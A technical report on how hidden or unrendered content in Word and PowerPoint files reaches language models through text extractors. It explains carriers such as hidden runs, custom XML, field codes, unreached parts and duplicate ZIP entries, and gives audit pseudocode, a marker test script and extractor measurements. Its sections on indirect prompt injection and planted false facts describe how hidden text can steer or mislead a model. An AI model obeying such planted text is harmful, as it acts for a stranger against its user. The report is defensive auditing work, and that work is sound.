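# Unrendered content in Word and PowerPoint files, and which of it reaches a language model

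## How an Office file is built and how its text reaches a model

A .docx or .pptx file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, most of them in XML, a notation that wraps text in named tags. Word and PowerPoint have used these formats by default since Office 2007, and an open standard, Office Open XML, describes them. When someone uploads such a file to a language model, a program called an extractor usually converts it to text first, and the model reads that text instead of seeing the page. The extracted text can include words that Word never displays and omit words that it does.

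### Package, parts and relationships

The archive is called a package in the standard, and each file inside it is a part. Anyone can see the parts by changing the file's extension to .zip and opening it. Ecma International's *Office Open XML Overview* (2008), an introduction from the body that first standardised the format, gives an example of a Word document with only three parts. The version below has the same structure, but uses Word's own folder name and a sentence with one bold word.

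```xml
<!-- [Content_Types].xml -->
<Types xmlns="http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/package/2006/content-types">
  <Override PartName="/word/document.xml"
    ContentType="application/vnd.openxmlformats-officedocument.wordprocessingml.document.main+xml"/>
  <Default ContentType="application/vnd.openxmlformats-package.relationships+xml"
    Extension="rels"/>
</Types>

<!-- _rels/.rels -->
<Relationships xmlns="http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/package/2006/relationships">
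  <Relationship Target="word/document.xml"
    Type="http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/2006/relationships/officeDocument"
    Id="rId1"/>
</Relationships>

<!-- word/document.xml -->
<w:document xmlns:w="http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/wordprocessingml/2006/main">
  <!-- one paragraph made of three runs -->
  <w:body>
    <w:p>
      <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">The meeting starts at </w:t></w:r>
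      <w:r><w:rPr><w:b/></w:rPr><w:t>noon</w:t></w:r>
      <w:r><w:t>.</w:t></w:r>
    </w:p>
  </w:body>
</w:document>
```

`[Content_Types].xml` gives a content type for every part, either by file extension or by the part's full name, so a program can tell a document body from a picture or a header. `_rels/.rels` holds relationships. A relationship is an entry that points from the package or one of its parts to another part or an outside address, and it has an ID, a type and a target. A program opening the file starts with `_rels/.rels`, looks for the relationship whose type ends in `officeDocument`, and follows its target to the main part.

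A part can have its own relationships. Those of `word/document.xml` are listed in `word/_rels/document.xml.rels` and point to the styles, headers, pictures and so on. Where the body contains a picture, its XML contains only an ID such as `rId4`, which the program looks up in the .rels file to find the image. Some targets are outside the file. *Essentials of the Open Packaging Conventions* (White, 2009), a Microsoft guide for programmers, shows a sample whose last entry is a hyperlink with the attribute `TargetMode="External"`. The package stores the address of such a target but not its content.

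White's firmest advice is never to rely on a part's location. The name `word/document.xml` is a convention that the standard does not require, as the Library of Congress points out in *DOCX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500:2008-2016, ECMA-376, Editions 1-5*. In Ecma International's example, the main part is `/document.xml`, at the top level. A script that opens `word/document.xml` by name would fail on that file, although it is valid.

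Real documents have more than three parts. *WordprocessingML*, the standard's clause on Word files, lists a sample package with sixteen items, including separate parts for comments, footnotes, endnotes, a header, a footer, settings and styles. Many of them can contain text.

### One sentence in Word, and the same sentence on a slide

In the example, the sentence is one paragraph (`w:p`) containing three runs (`w:r`). A run is a stretch of text with uniform formatting, so the bold word needs a separate run from the text before and after it. The characters are in `w:t` elements, which a program has to join without adding spaces to recover the sentence. Word also splits text into runs during ordinary editing, so a search of the raw XML for a whole phrase can fail even when the phrase is visible on the page.

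The formatting that controls whether text appears is also stored outside `w:t`. If the middle run's properties contained `<w:vanish/>` instead of `<w:b/>`, Word would hide "noon" in its default view, but the `w:t` element would not change. An extractor that collects `w:t` elements and ignores run properties would return the full sentence in both cases.

Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML document* calls each region of content in a Word file a "story". The main story is the only one a valid document must have. Headers, footers, footnotes, endnotes, comments and text boxes are also stories, and most are stored in separate parts of the file. So even a footer that appears on every printed page is not in `word/document.xml`, which contains only a reference to it.

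PowerPoint gives each slide its own part, usually with a name like `ppt/slides/slide1.xml`. The text sits inside shapes, and the counterpart of `w:t` is `a:t`:

```xml
<p:sp>
  <!-- name, position and size of the shape -->
  <p:txBody>
    <a:bodyPr/>
    <a:p>
      <a:r><a:t>The meeting starts at noon.</a:t></a:r>
    </a:p>
  </p:txBody>
</p:sp>
```

The prefix `p:` marks PresentationML, the vocabulary for slides, and `a:` marks DrawingML, a vocabulary for shapes and their text that Word and Excel also use. Each shape has coordinates, but the format sets no reading order for the shapes on a slide, so the order of the extracted text depends on the extractor. The namespace strings in Microsoft's *Structure of a PresentationML Document* begin with "https", while those in actual files begin with "http". Parsers compare these strings exactly, so a search that uses the "https" version finds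 nothing.

### Why the file holds more than it shows

Much of the undisplayed material is there for compatibility with older documents and different programs. By 2008, according to Ecma International, more than 500 million people had made documents in the older binary formats, and estimates of the number of documents exceeded 40 billion. The new format had to preserve everything in them. It also had to work in programs with different abilities, so a file may store several versions of the same content, and each program uses the one it can handle. According to the overview, this creates a privacy risk because after someone edits one version, another may still contain the old text, which the author may believe is gone. Ecma International leaves it to the application to delete or update the other versions.

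Office files also contain unrendered content for other programs to use. A company can store data such as a customer's name and the deal size as XML of its own design, in the same file as the document, so that its contract system can read them without searching the prose. The format also provides extension lists, which hold arbitrary XML with no visual form.

Office files can also contain saved results. Word saves the page breaks it last calculated, so a simple reader for blind users can turn pages without working out the layout itself. A control or outside program that draws part of the page may save a picture of its last output, in case the next computer cannot run it. Files also keep tracked changes and comments from the writing process, and instructions for rebuilding a table of contents.

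Hidden material is therefore quite ordinary. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of how extractors handle Office files, Li (2026) found hidden text in 7% of 1,000 Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of 312 presentations. The sample came from a corpus of government documents and from national open-data portals, so the shares in a law firm or a bank may be quite different. Still, an auditor who treats all undisplayed text as a sign of attack will raise an alarm over most slide decks.

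### The human view

In this report, the human view is what Word or PowerPoint shows in its default view to someone who does not reveal hidden content or open the XML. The definition follows Li, who takes print layout as the default in Word and the slide show as the default in PowerPoint. The human view includes headers, footers and footnotes. It excludes speaker notes and the alternative text of pictures, even though a presenter can bring up both with a click or two.

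What a person sees depends on the application, because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. Li argues that the standard determines most of what is displayed, such as whether a run is hidden, and leaves layout to the software. That is a good starting point, but Office sometimes departs from the standard or extends it, and some of the technical documents indexed in Microsoft's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Standards Support* record where. When a decision depends on one particular construct, opening a test file in the application that people actually use is safer than relying on the specification.

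Extracted text can differ from the human view in two ways. Text is hidden but read when the extractor includes it although the reader can't see it, as a careless extractor does with a `w:vanish` run. Text is shown but dropped when the reader sees it but the extractor leaves it out, as often happens to footers.

### Three routes from file to model

The crudest way to get text out of a package is a raw XML sweep. A script unzips the file and collects the text of every XML part, or every text node of one part, without applying display rules. Sweeping the whole package picks up comments, hidden runs, document properties and leftover copies along with the body. It can still miss text stored in attributes, which sit inside the tags. For example, a sweep that collects only the text between tags misses a picture's alternative text.

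Library extraction uses a document library to read selected parts and elements of a file. For example, the sample code in Microsoft's *Get all the text in a slide in a presentation* opens the presentation part, finds the wanted slide through its relationship ID, and joins the `a:t` elements in each of the slide's DrawingML paragraphs. It doesn't open the part that holds the speaker notes, so it omits them. It also doesn't check a shape's position or whether the slide is hidden, so it extracts text beyond the slide's edge and text on hidden slides.

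Designing an extractor involves choices of this kind, which Li sorts into selection (which parts and elements to read), interpretation (whether to apply display rules to them) and serialization (how to order the pieces). Library authors have made different choices, and the output of all ten widely used extractors that Li tested differed from the human view somewhere.

The rendering route first lays the file out as pages or images and then reads those, typically with a model that accepts pictures. It comes closest to what a person sees. Li estimates that rendering a document and having a vision model read it costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting its text, and the gap is wider for long documents. The layout also depends on the software that renders the file, so a page rendered by LibreOffice may differ from the one Word would show. Some pipelines convert the file to PDF and then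 read the PDF's text layer instead of the page image. This can bring back text that a person could not make out on the page. In one of Li's tests, text half a point high got past a checker that read the text layer.

Chat assistants mostly have a fixed pipeline, which their makers do not document. Coding agents, models that write and run their own commands, may take any of the three routes. In Li's trials, GitHub's Copilot CLI converted documents with pandoc, a general file converter, while Claude Code and Google's Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts. An agent may also use a different tool the next time it opens the same file. An audit of what the model reads therefore has to account for every route the agent's tools allow, not just one library.

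### Planted instructions, and facts that are wrong or missing

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads while it does a user's task. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a report that contains a sentence telling the model to do something else. The request and the report both reach the model as text, and a model does not reliably distinguish the user's words from those of a stranger who wrote the document. Hiding the planted text makes this easier to get away with, because the person who uploads the file sees nothing odd. *PhantomLint* (2025), which proposes a detector for hidden prompts, reports that many academic papers contained them in white letters on a white page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompts in PDF files, reviews research reporting that such prompts can change the scores and written feedback that a model gives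 as a reviewer.

A file can also mislead a model without containing any instructions. Li built a compliance report with a hidden run claiming a security certification the organisation did not have, and a pump manual with a visible footer giving the maximum safe pressure as 80 psi. An extractor that read the hidden run and skipped the footer gave the model a false fact from the report and left out a vital one from the manual. To confirm that extraction caused the errors, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text and a neutral question. In all ten trials, all three reported the certification and said the pressure limit was not stated. With text from clean versions of the documents, they answered correctly every time. Better reasoning would not have helped much, because the extracted text contained no sign that anything was wrong.

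Planted instructions and wrong or missing facts call for different defences. Training a model to ignore commands inside documents, or scanning the text for them, may reduce the harm from planted instructions. Neither helps with a false certification, which reads like any other sentence, or with a footer that never reached the model. Deleting all hidden content removes the false certification and any planted instruction that relies on being hidden, but it doesn't restore the footer or remove instructions in plain view. Facts can also be wrong or missing without an attacker. Li found footers in 56% of the Word documents, and an extractor that reads only the main part misses them all. The danger is greatest when one person looks over the file and another acts on the model's answer.

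### Six carriers

A carrier is a place in the package that can hold text the reader does not see. Hidden runs and speaker notes are simple cases. Six others are less familiar, and they differ a good deal in which extractors pick them up:

- A custom XML part holds data in tags of an organisation's own design, for other programs to read.
- An `altChunk` element marks the spot where Word should import a whole document in another format, such as an HTML page, when it opens the file.
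- An alternate content block stores two or more versions of the same thing, such as a text box, so that newer and older programs can each show the one they support.
- A field code is an instruction to Word, for instance to build a table of contents, that the file stores next to the result Word last produced.
- An embedded object is another file, such as a spreadsheet, inside the package, often with a picture standing in for it on the page.
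- A remote template reference is a relationship from the document's settings to a template at an outside address, whose text is not in the package at all.

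## Listing every part of a file, including parts that nothing refers to

An audit starts with two lists. The first is the ZIP directory, which names every entry in the archive. The second contains the parts an application would find by following the file's relationships. In an ordinary document the lists nearly match. Word has no path to an entry that is only on the first list, but a script that unzips the file and reads everything will read it.

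### The relationship walk

The second list comes from a walk that starts at `_rels/.rels` and follows each relationship to its target, then follows that target's own relationships, until it finds no new parts. OpenOffice's *OOXML/Open Packaging Conventions (OPC)* describes the structure as a directed graph, with parts as the points and relationships as one-way arrows between them. White notes that several arrows can lead to the same part. Arrows can also form loops. For example, a PowerPoint slide master points to its layouts and each layout points back to its master, so a program that doesn't record which parts it has visited will never finish.

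```
entries = every name in the ZIP directory, repeats included
if two names have the same key(): refuse the file

status of every entry = "unreached"
status of [Content_Types].xml = "structure"
external = empty list
to_visit = [package root]
seen = {package root}

while to_visit is not empty:
    source = remove one item from to_visit
    rels = relationships file of source   # root:    _rels/.rels

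# x/a.xml: x/_rels/a.xml.rels
    if rels is not in entries: continue
    status of rels = "structure"
    for each relationship r in rels:
        if r.TargetMode is "External":
            add (source, r.Type, r.Target) to external
            continue
        target = resolve(r.Target, starting from source)
        if target is not in entries:
            report target as missing
            continue
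        status of target = "reached"
        if target is not in seen: add it to seen and to to_visit

key(name): drop a leading slash, decode %-escapes, lower-case the rest
```

External targets go on a separate list because they have no entry in the archive. A relationship without a `TargetMode` is internal. The comparisons with `entries` and `seen` should use `key()` too, because part names are case-insensitive.

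Most mistakes happen in `resolve`. A target is relative to the folder of the part that owns the relationship, so `../notes/review.xml` means different files in two .rels files at different depths, as the software vendor losLab points out. A target may also start with a slash, meaning the top of the package, while names in the ZIP directory have no leading slash. A resolver that overlooks this will report many existing parts as missing. Microsoft's *OPC implementation test documents* (2007) supplies three files for checking such code, one each for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Their main parts are named `whatever.xml` and sit outside the usual folders, and Office 2007 opens all three.

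A part reached by following relationships may still be invisible. Word shows a header only if the body contains a reference to its relationship ID, so a header can have a valid relationship and appear on no page. Prism, the extractor that Li built to reproduce the human view, therefore treats headers, footers and notes as invisible unless the body refers to them. Similarly, `ppt/presentation.xml` lists the slides in a PowerPoint show, and a common recipe for deleting a slide with the library python-pptx removes the slide from that list but leaves its part and its relationship in the file. The walk then reaches the complete deleted slide, even though it is no longer in the show. Recording the ID and type of each relationship during the walk helps an auditor look for these cases afterwards.

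### The marker file

The tests in the rest of this report use one Word file, a one-page report on an invented supplier, Harrow Lane Paper. The file has a few ordinary sentences about deliveries and prices, and a marker string in each carrier. For comparison, it also has markers in the body, the footer and a hidden run.

| Marker | Carrier | Part | Where in the part | Shown in Word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
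| `QXBODY` | none (visible sentence) | `word/document.xml` | `w:t` | yes |
| `QXFOOT` | none (visible footer) | `word/footer1.xml` | `w:t` | yes |
| `QXHIDDEN` | hidden run | `word/document.xml` | `w:t` in a run with `w:vanish` | no |
| `QXCUSTOM` | custom XML part | `customXml/item1.xml` | text of a `note` element | no |
| `QXCHUNK` | `altChunk` | `word/chunk1.html` | text of an HTML paragraph | yes, after import |
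| `QXCHOICE` | alternate content, newer version | `word/document.xml` | `w:t` inside `mc:Choice` | yes |
| `QXFALLBACK` | alternate content, older version | `word/document.xml` | `w:t` inside `mc:Fallback` | no |
| `QXCODE` | field code | `word/document.xml` | `w:instrText` | no |
| `QXRESULT` | stored result of that field | `word/document.xml` | `w:t` in the field's result | yes |
| `QXEMBED` | embedded object | `word/embeddings/prices.docx` | `w:t` in that file's own body | no |
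| `QXREMOTE` | remote template reference | `word/_rels/settings.xml.rels` | `Target` attribute | no |
| `QXSPARE` | unreached part | `word/header9.xml` | `w:t` | no |

The markers contain only letters because some extractors write Markdown and escape underscores with a backslash, which would make a search fail. No marker is contained in another. The field is `QUOTE "QXCODE"`. Word would replace `QXRESULT` with `QXCODE` if it recalculated the field, so the opening `w:fldChar` is locked with `w:fldLock="true"`.

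The unreferenced part has the name and contents of a header, and `[Content_Types].xml` declares it as one, but no relationship points to it. The name matters because some extractors choose parts by file name. The Python package docx2txt reads every entry that matches `word/header[0-9]*.xml`, whether or not the document uses it. It would skip the same part if it were called `spare.xml`.

A short script should assemble the file, writing each part into a new ZIP archive. The relationships of the main part are as follows, with `...` for the long standard prefix of each type:

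```xml
<!-- word/_rels/document.xml.rels -->
<Relationship Id="rId1" Type=".../settings"  Target="settings.xml"/>
<Relationship Id="rId2" Type=".../footer"    Target="footer1.xml"/>
<Relationship Id="rId3" Type=".../customXml" Target="../customXml/item1.xml"/>
<Relationship Id="rId4" Type=".../aFChunk"   Target="chunk1.html"/>
<Relationship Id="rId5" Type=".../package"   Target="embeddings/prices.docx"/>
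<Relationship Id="rId6" Type=".../image"     Target="media/image1.png"/>
```

`image1.png` is the picture that stands in for the embedded file. Word may try to fetch a remote template when it opens a document, so the address containing `QXREMOTE` should use a host name ending in `.invalid`, which is reserved for names that never resolve. It is best not to save the file from Word, because Word would turn the imported HTML into ordinary paragraphs and might drop other parts. Keeping a checksum of the original makes an accidental save easy to detect.

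The walk should classify the twelve entries like this:

```
structure  [Content_Types].xml
           _rels/.rels
           word/_rels/document.xml.rels
           word/_rels/settings.xml.rels
reached    word/document.xml
           word/settings.xml
           word/footer1.xml
           word/chunk1.html
           word/embeddings/prices.docx
           word/media/image1.png
           customXml/item1.xml
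unreached  word/header9.xml

external   word/settings.xml -> attachedTemplate
```

`prices.docx` is itself a package, so it needs its own walk. `QXREMOTE` is in a file that the walk marks as structure, which is a good reason to keep such files after the walk has used them.

### What programs do with an unreached part

The standard requires Word and any other program that opens the file to ignore unknown parts. John Haug of Microsoft quotes the rule, that they "shall be ignored on document consumption", in Haug (2015), *Seemingly-orphan parts*, on the mailing list of the committee that maintains the format. A program may keep or discard these parts when it saves the file. To check whether a particular version of Word complies, a reader can open a copy of the marker file in it, look for `QXSPARE`, save the copy and list its entries again.

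Haug was answering Murata Makoto, another committee member, who thought that programs should never discard such parts but knew of implementations that do. XML can point to another part with an ordinary `href` attribute, without any relationship, and a program that can't process that XML can't detect that the part is in use. An auditor should therefore search the other parts for an unreached part's name before treating it as a leftover.

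The walk does reach parts that have a relationship of an unfamiliar type. In a small test reported in *A thought on MCE Best Practices*, Cave (2015) added a file of book-trade metadata to a Word document and gave it a relationship with a made-up type. Word 2013 kept the file when it saved the document, while LibreOffice removed the file and the relationship. The standard allows either behavior. One file in two programs is thin evidence about current versions, but it shows why an audit has to work on the file as it arrived, because a pipeline that first converts uploads with LibreOffice may delete what the auditor is looking for. Microsoft's Doug Mahugh points out in *stylesWithEffects / musings* (Mahugh, 2010) that these parts needn't contain XML, so a script that parses every part as XML may fail on some.

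A library that follows relationships doesn't load unreached parts. When python-pptx opens a presentation, it does much the same walk as the pseudocode above, skips external targets, and builds its objects from the parts it reached, so text in an unreached part can't get into its output. If the program then saves the presentation, the new file lacks that part. Other libraries, such as docx2txt, choose parts by name, and their documentation rarely mentions this. Li added logging to `zipfile`, Python's standard module for ZIP archives, to record which entries each Python extractor opened.

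A raw XML sweep of the whole package also reads the part that nothing refers to, and `QXSPARE` appears in the output like any other line of text. A sweep limited to `word/document.xml` misses it. A coding agent that unpacks the archive and searches all the files is in effect doing a full sweep.

### Two entries with the same name

The walk relies on each part having a unique name. The packaging rules require this, and the OPC Foundation, an industrial-automation body that uses the same container, restates the requirement in *G.2 Parts*. ZIP itself has no such rule. An archive can contain two entries called `word/document.xml` with different text, as Alpha-Omega (2025), an open-source security project, explains in a white paper on archive formats.

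Which text a program reads then depends on how it looks up names. A program that searches the directory and stops at the first match reads the first entry. One that loads the directory into a table keyed by name usually reads the last, because each later entry overwrites the earlier one. Python's `zipfile` works this way. As a result, a loop that opens each name in `namelist()` reads the last entry twice and never reads the first. A loop over `infolist()` that opens each returned object reads both.

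Before version 5.4.0, Apache POI, a Java library for Office files, accepted files in which two entries had the same name. A malicious user could add a duplicate entry, and different products might then read different data from the same file. *CVE-2025-31672* (Fanning, 2025), an advisory published in April, rates the flaw as moderate and covers .docx, .pptx and .xlsx files. Version 5.4.0 throws an exception instead of choosing an entry. Apache Tika, a widely used text extractor, uses POI to parse Office files, so anyone running Tika should check which version of POI it includes. The exception only helps if the pipeline stops there. Many pipelines catch an extractor's error and try the next extractor, which may accept the file and pick an entry.

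ZIP readers can also disagree for reasons other than duplicate names. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages. The study used a purpose-built program, ZipDiff, which generates altered ZIP files, gives each one to all the parsers and compares their output. The differences revealed 14 types of ambiguity, 10 of them new. In tests on sample files constructed for each type, 1,221 of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers disagreed on at least one type.

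Because these files were made to be ambiguous, the result doesn't show how often parsers disagree over ordinary documents. But an attacker can choose the file, and two parsers that are safe to combine are hard to find. One of the five attacks You et al. demonstrated spoofed the content of an Office document. Others got past email security gateways and altered signed Java archives. In response, Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot each issued a CVE, a numbered public record of a security flaw.

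Repairing a damaged file in LibreOffice can produce a different document. Every ZIP entry has a short header, and a central directory at the end of the archive lists all the entries. If the central directory is corrupt, LibreOffice offers to repair the file by scanning for the individual headers, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7788*. An attacker could use this to make a repaired document show a signature status that wasn't valid for the recovered content. LibreOffice now treats all signatures as invalid in repair mode, but it still repairs files by scanning, so a program that uses the central directory and one that repairs the file may find different entries.

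### What a checker should refuse

The safest policy is to reject an ambiguous file and ask the sender for a new copy. Picking one of two entries is risky because the checker can't know which one the reader's copy of Word will use. A checker that runs before any extractor should refuse a file when:

- Two entries have the same name.
- Two names differ only in case, a leading slash or percent-escapes. Microsoft changed its .NET packaging library to reject names that differ only in case, after some versions had loaded such files with ambiguous results. A plain ZIP reader still opens them and shows every entry.
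- The central directory and the individual headers disagree about an entry's name or size, or there is a header that the directory doesn't list.
- The archive has more than one end-of-directory record, or opens only after repair.

The current packaging standard, ISO/IEC (2021), has an annex of constraints on the use of ZIP features, and a checker can enforce those too. The checker's builder can test it on the sample files from *ZipDiff*, which is public. *ZipDiff* recommends at least 128 GB of memory for the full search for new ambiguities, but constructing the known samples and running all 50 parsers on them took about 40 minutes on the machine used for the paper.

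If refusing files would lose too much business, the pipeline can unpack each upload once, with one parser, and write the parts into a new archive. Every later step must use the new archive, and so must anyone who checks the model's answer against the file. A person who opens the original may still see different text from what the model received. Rewriting also breaks any digital signature that covers the old file's exact bytes.

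Unreached parts are a weaker signal, and refusing every file that has one would reject harmless documents. For example, unzipping and rezipping a document on a Mac can add `__MACOSX` entries that no relationship refers to. The order of entries is an even weaker signal. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Open Packaging Conventions* notes that `[Content_Types].xml` and `_rels/.rels` normally come first and second, and that editing with a ZIP tool often changes this order without affecting how the file opens. Both signals are worth logging. For text extraction, it is enough to keep unreached parts out of the model's input and save their names and contents for the auditor.

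## Testing what an extractor reads

The surest way to find out what an extractor reads is to run it on the marker file and search the output. Li tested ten extractors in much this way. The method works for extractors written in any programming language, because it needs only an input file and the extracted text.

### The marker test

1. Open the marker file in the version of Word that people actually use, and check the last column of the marker table against the screen.
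2. Run the extractor with the live system's version, arguments and output format. Save the text as the model would receive it, after any cleaning or truncation.
3. Search the saved text for each marker.
4. Log which parts the extractor opened.
5. Dump every entry in the package and check that each marker is really there.
6. Keep the results, and repeat the test whenever the extractor, its settings or a library beneath it changes.

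Checking what Office displays is worthwhile because predictions from the standard often fail. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the standard for constructs that Office and an extractor might treat differently, and build a small file for each. Each file contained one word that Office should display and one that it should not. When the researchers opened 542 of these files in Office, 130 did not display as predicted. Some of the 130 files may have been faulty, but a tester's own marker file can be faulty too, so the check is still useful.

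The script below does the searching, logging and dumping. Its `extract` argument is any function that takes a file path and returns text.

```python
import io
import zipfile

SHOWN = ["QXBODY", "QXFOOT", "QXCHUNK", "QXCHOICE", "QXRESULT"]
HIDDEN = ["QXHIDDEN", "QXCUSTOM", "QXFALLBACK", "QXCODE",
          "QXEMBED", "QXREMOTE", "QXSPARE"]

def entries(data, prefix=""):
    """Name and bytes of every entry, including those of embedded packages."""
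    with zipfile.ZipFile(io.BytesIO(data)) as z:
        for info in z.infolist():
            raw = z.read(info)
            yield prefix + info.filename, raw
            if raw.startswith(b"PK\x03\x04"):
                yield from entries(raw, prefix + info.filename + " > ")

def marker_test(extract, path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        dump = list(entries(f.read()))

    opened = set()
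    real_open = zipfile.ZipFile.open

    def logging_open(self, name, *args, **kwargs):
        opened.add(getattr(name, "filename", name))
        return real_open(self, name, *args, **kwargs)

    zipfile.ZipFile.open = logging_open
    try:
        text = extract(path)
    finally:
        zipfile.ZipFile.open = real_open

    for marker in SHOWN + HIDDEN:
        home = [name for name, raw in dump if marker.encode() in raw]
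        read = marker in text
        if not home:
            verdict = "NOT IN FILE"
        elif read and marker in HIDDEN:
            verdict = "hidden but read"
        elif not read and marker in SHOWN:
            verdict = "shown but dropped"
        else:
            verdict = "matches Word"
        print(marker, verdict, home)
    print("opened:", sorted(opened))
```

`QXBODY` is the control. If it is missing from the output, the run failed, and the absence of the other markers doesn't show that the extractor skips them. Some extractors may stop with an error on one unusual construct, such as the imported HTML. In that case, separate files with one marker each will show which construct caused the error.

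When a marker is missing from the output, the dump shows whether the extractor dropped it or the script that built the file never wrote it. Li's reference dump covered the text of every XML part. The dump above covers the bytes of every entry, because `QXCHUNK` is in an HTML file and `QXREMOTE` is in an attribute. It also unpacks the embedded document, because a plain search can't match its compressed contents.

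The log helps explain a missing marker. If `word/footer1.xml` is not in the list, the extractor never opened the footer. If it is, the extractor loaded the footer and then discarded its text, which a different setting or function call might recover. A part in the log has not necessarily reached the model. For example, python-docx loads the parts it can reach by relationships when it opens a file, but its usual text functions return only a little of what it loaded. The log works only for extractors that use Python's `zipfile`. For pandoc or Tika, it stays empty, so the tester can check only the output.

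The test is worth repeating after every upgrade because a new release can change what an extractor reads. When Liu and colleagues ran two releases of pandoc on the same Word files, version 3.8.3 missed a text box placed beyond the edge of the page in every file, and version 3.10 extracted it in every file. Anyone who upgraded would have started sending that hidden text to the model without changing their own code. The output format also affects what is extracted, since pandoc includes the address behind a link when it writes Markdown but drops it when it writes plain text. With the version and settings fixed, each tool gave the same result on all ten documents that the researchers made for each construct, so one run per configuration is usually enough for a local extractor.

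### Three naive extractors

Many scripts for reading Word files are only a few lines long. The three functions below are typical, and their results on the marker file follow from where each marker is stored.

```python
import zipfile
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET

W = "{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/wordprocessingml/2006/main}"

def every_part(path):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        return "\n".join("".join(ET.fromstring(z.read(i)).itertext())
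                         for i in z.infolist() if i.filename.endswith(".xml"))

def body_text_nodes(path):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        return "".join(ET.fromstring(z.read("word/document.xml")).itertext())

def body_wt(path):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        root = ET.fromstring(z.read("word/document.xml"))
    return "".join(t.text or "" for t in root.iter(W + "t"))
```

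| Marker | Shown in Word? | `every_part` | `body_text_nodes` | `body_wt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `QXBODY` | yes | read | read | read |
| `QXFOOT` | yes | read | – | – |
| `QXCHUNK` | yes | – | – | – |
| `QXCHOICE` | yes | read | read | read |
| `QXRESULT` | yes | read | read | read |
| `QXHIDDEN` | no | read | read | read |
| `QXFALLBACK` | no | read | read | read |
| `QXCODE` | no | read | read | – |
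| `QXCUSTOM` | no | read | – | – |
| `QXSPARE` | no | read | – | – |
| `QXEMBED` | no | – | – | – |
| `QXREMOTE` | no | – | – | – |

`every_part` recovers the footer, but it also returns five markers that Word does not show. Restricting the search to `word/document.xml` removes the custom XML and the unreached header, but also the footer. Keeping only `w:t` elements then removes the field code. It also drops text deleted with tracked changes on, because Word moves that text into `w:delText`. The hidden run and the fallback remain after both restrictions because they consist of ordinary `w:t` elements inside the body. In a normal document, the two versions of a text box usually contain the same words, so all three functions would return those words twice.

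None of the functions returns the imported HTML, although a reader would see it in Word. Adding `.html` to the file filter in `every_part` would make that function return it. A coding agent that unzips the file and searches the folder for `QX` would find every marker except `QXEMBED`, which is still compressed inside a second archive.

Similar code has been online for years. *docx2txt* (Kak, 2009), a script unrelated to the later Python package of that name, removes all the markup and keeps the remaining text. A short function that multinucliated (2020) copied from an earlier author opens only `word/document.xml`, and the code in a blog post by virantha (2013) walks the XML tree and returns only the `w:t` elements. A coding agent asked to read a .docx file may well write something close to one of these.

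The text a proper library returns can depend on a single function call. *docx2python* returns headers, footers, body, footnotes, endnotes and document properties as separate values. Its `document` value joins the header, body and footer, and `text` returns everything as one string. Two programs using the same version of this library can therefore give a model different text from the same file, so the marker test has to run on the call the pipeline makes.

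### What source code and markers each miss

Reading an extractor's source code looks more thorough than testing it, because the code should contain every element that the extractor can read. In practice a search of the code can miss nearly all of them. python-pptx, for example, declares its tags in one place and reads them in another:

```python
class CT_RegularTextRun(BaseOxmlElement):
    rPr = ZeroOrOne("a:rPr")   # the declaration contains the tag

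run.rPr                        # this line reads the element
```

When Python creates the class, python-pptx replaces the declaration with a function that looks up `a:rPr`. The line that later reads the element contains neither the tag nor a call to any search function, so a tool that traces function calls and text strings misses it. Li tried such a tool on python-pptx and found two elements. Li then wrote an analysis that handles the declarations, which found 179 elements and 67 attributes in python-pptx, and 122 elements and 58 attributes in python-docx.

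Even a complete list doesn't show what reaches the model, because many extractors are built on a general library and pass on only part of what it can read. The list is most useful for deciding where to put markers, which is how Li used it. Some of the attributes, such as the one that hides a slide, contain no text but control whether or where text appears, so their markers need to go in the text they affect.

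Finding a marker in the output proves that the text arrived, but the extractor may have changed its order or joined it to other text. Li split the word "unauthorized" into two runs, "un" and "authorized", and all six Word extractors tested joined them, which is correct when both runs are visible. But if the "un" run is hidden, Word shows "authorized", while an extractor that reads hidden runs gives the model "unauthorized". A marker test would show that the extractor reads hidden runs, but not that one of them had reversed the meaning of a visible word.

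On slides, the problem is the order in which extractors return text. Li placed four text boxes in two rows, A and B above C and D, with the right-hand box of each row very slightly higher than the left, and stored the boxes in a scrambled order. A person reads A B C D. python-pptx and Apache Tika followed the stored order and returned C A D B. markitdown, Microsoft's converter to Markdown, and unstructured, a popular library for loading documents, sorted the boxes top to bottom and then left to right, so they put the higher box in each row first and returned B A D C. Only Docling, IBM's document converter, returned A B C D. All five extractors would have passed a test that only checked whether each letter was present.

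Two additions to the test files catch such changes. One is a marker split across two runs, such as `QXSPL` and `ITRUN`, where the test searches for the joined word `QXSPLITRUN`. The other is a slide like Li's, where the test checks the order of the markers.

### Ten extractors measured

Li chose the ten extractors by downloads, popularity on GitHub, use as the default loader in common frameworks, and backing from a large company. A channel, as Li defines it, is any place in a file where text can sit, visible or not. Li ran each extractor through its default text interface on files with a marker in every channel that the source analysis suggested.

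At least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees on 31 channels. Of these, 19 were hidden from the person but read by an extractor, and 12 were shown to the person but dropped by an extractor. PowerPoint had ten of the hidden channels and one of the dropped ones, Word had four and eight, and Excel had the rest. The table below gives Li's counts for each extractor, with a dash where the extractor doesn't handle the format or Li didn't test it.

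| Extractor | Word: hidden but read | Word: shown but dropped | PowerPoint: hidden but read | PowerPoint: shown but dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Tika | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Docling | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| docx2python | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| markitdown | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| python-docx | 1 | 6 | – | – |
| python-pptx | – | – | 7 | 1 |
| unstructured | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

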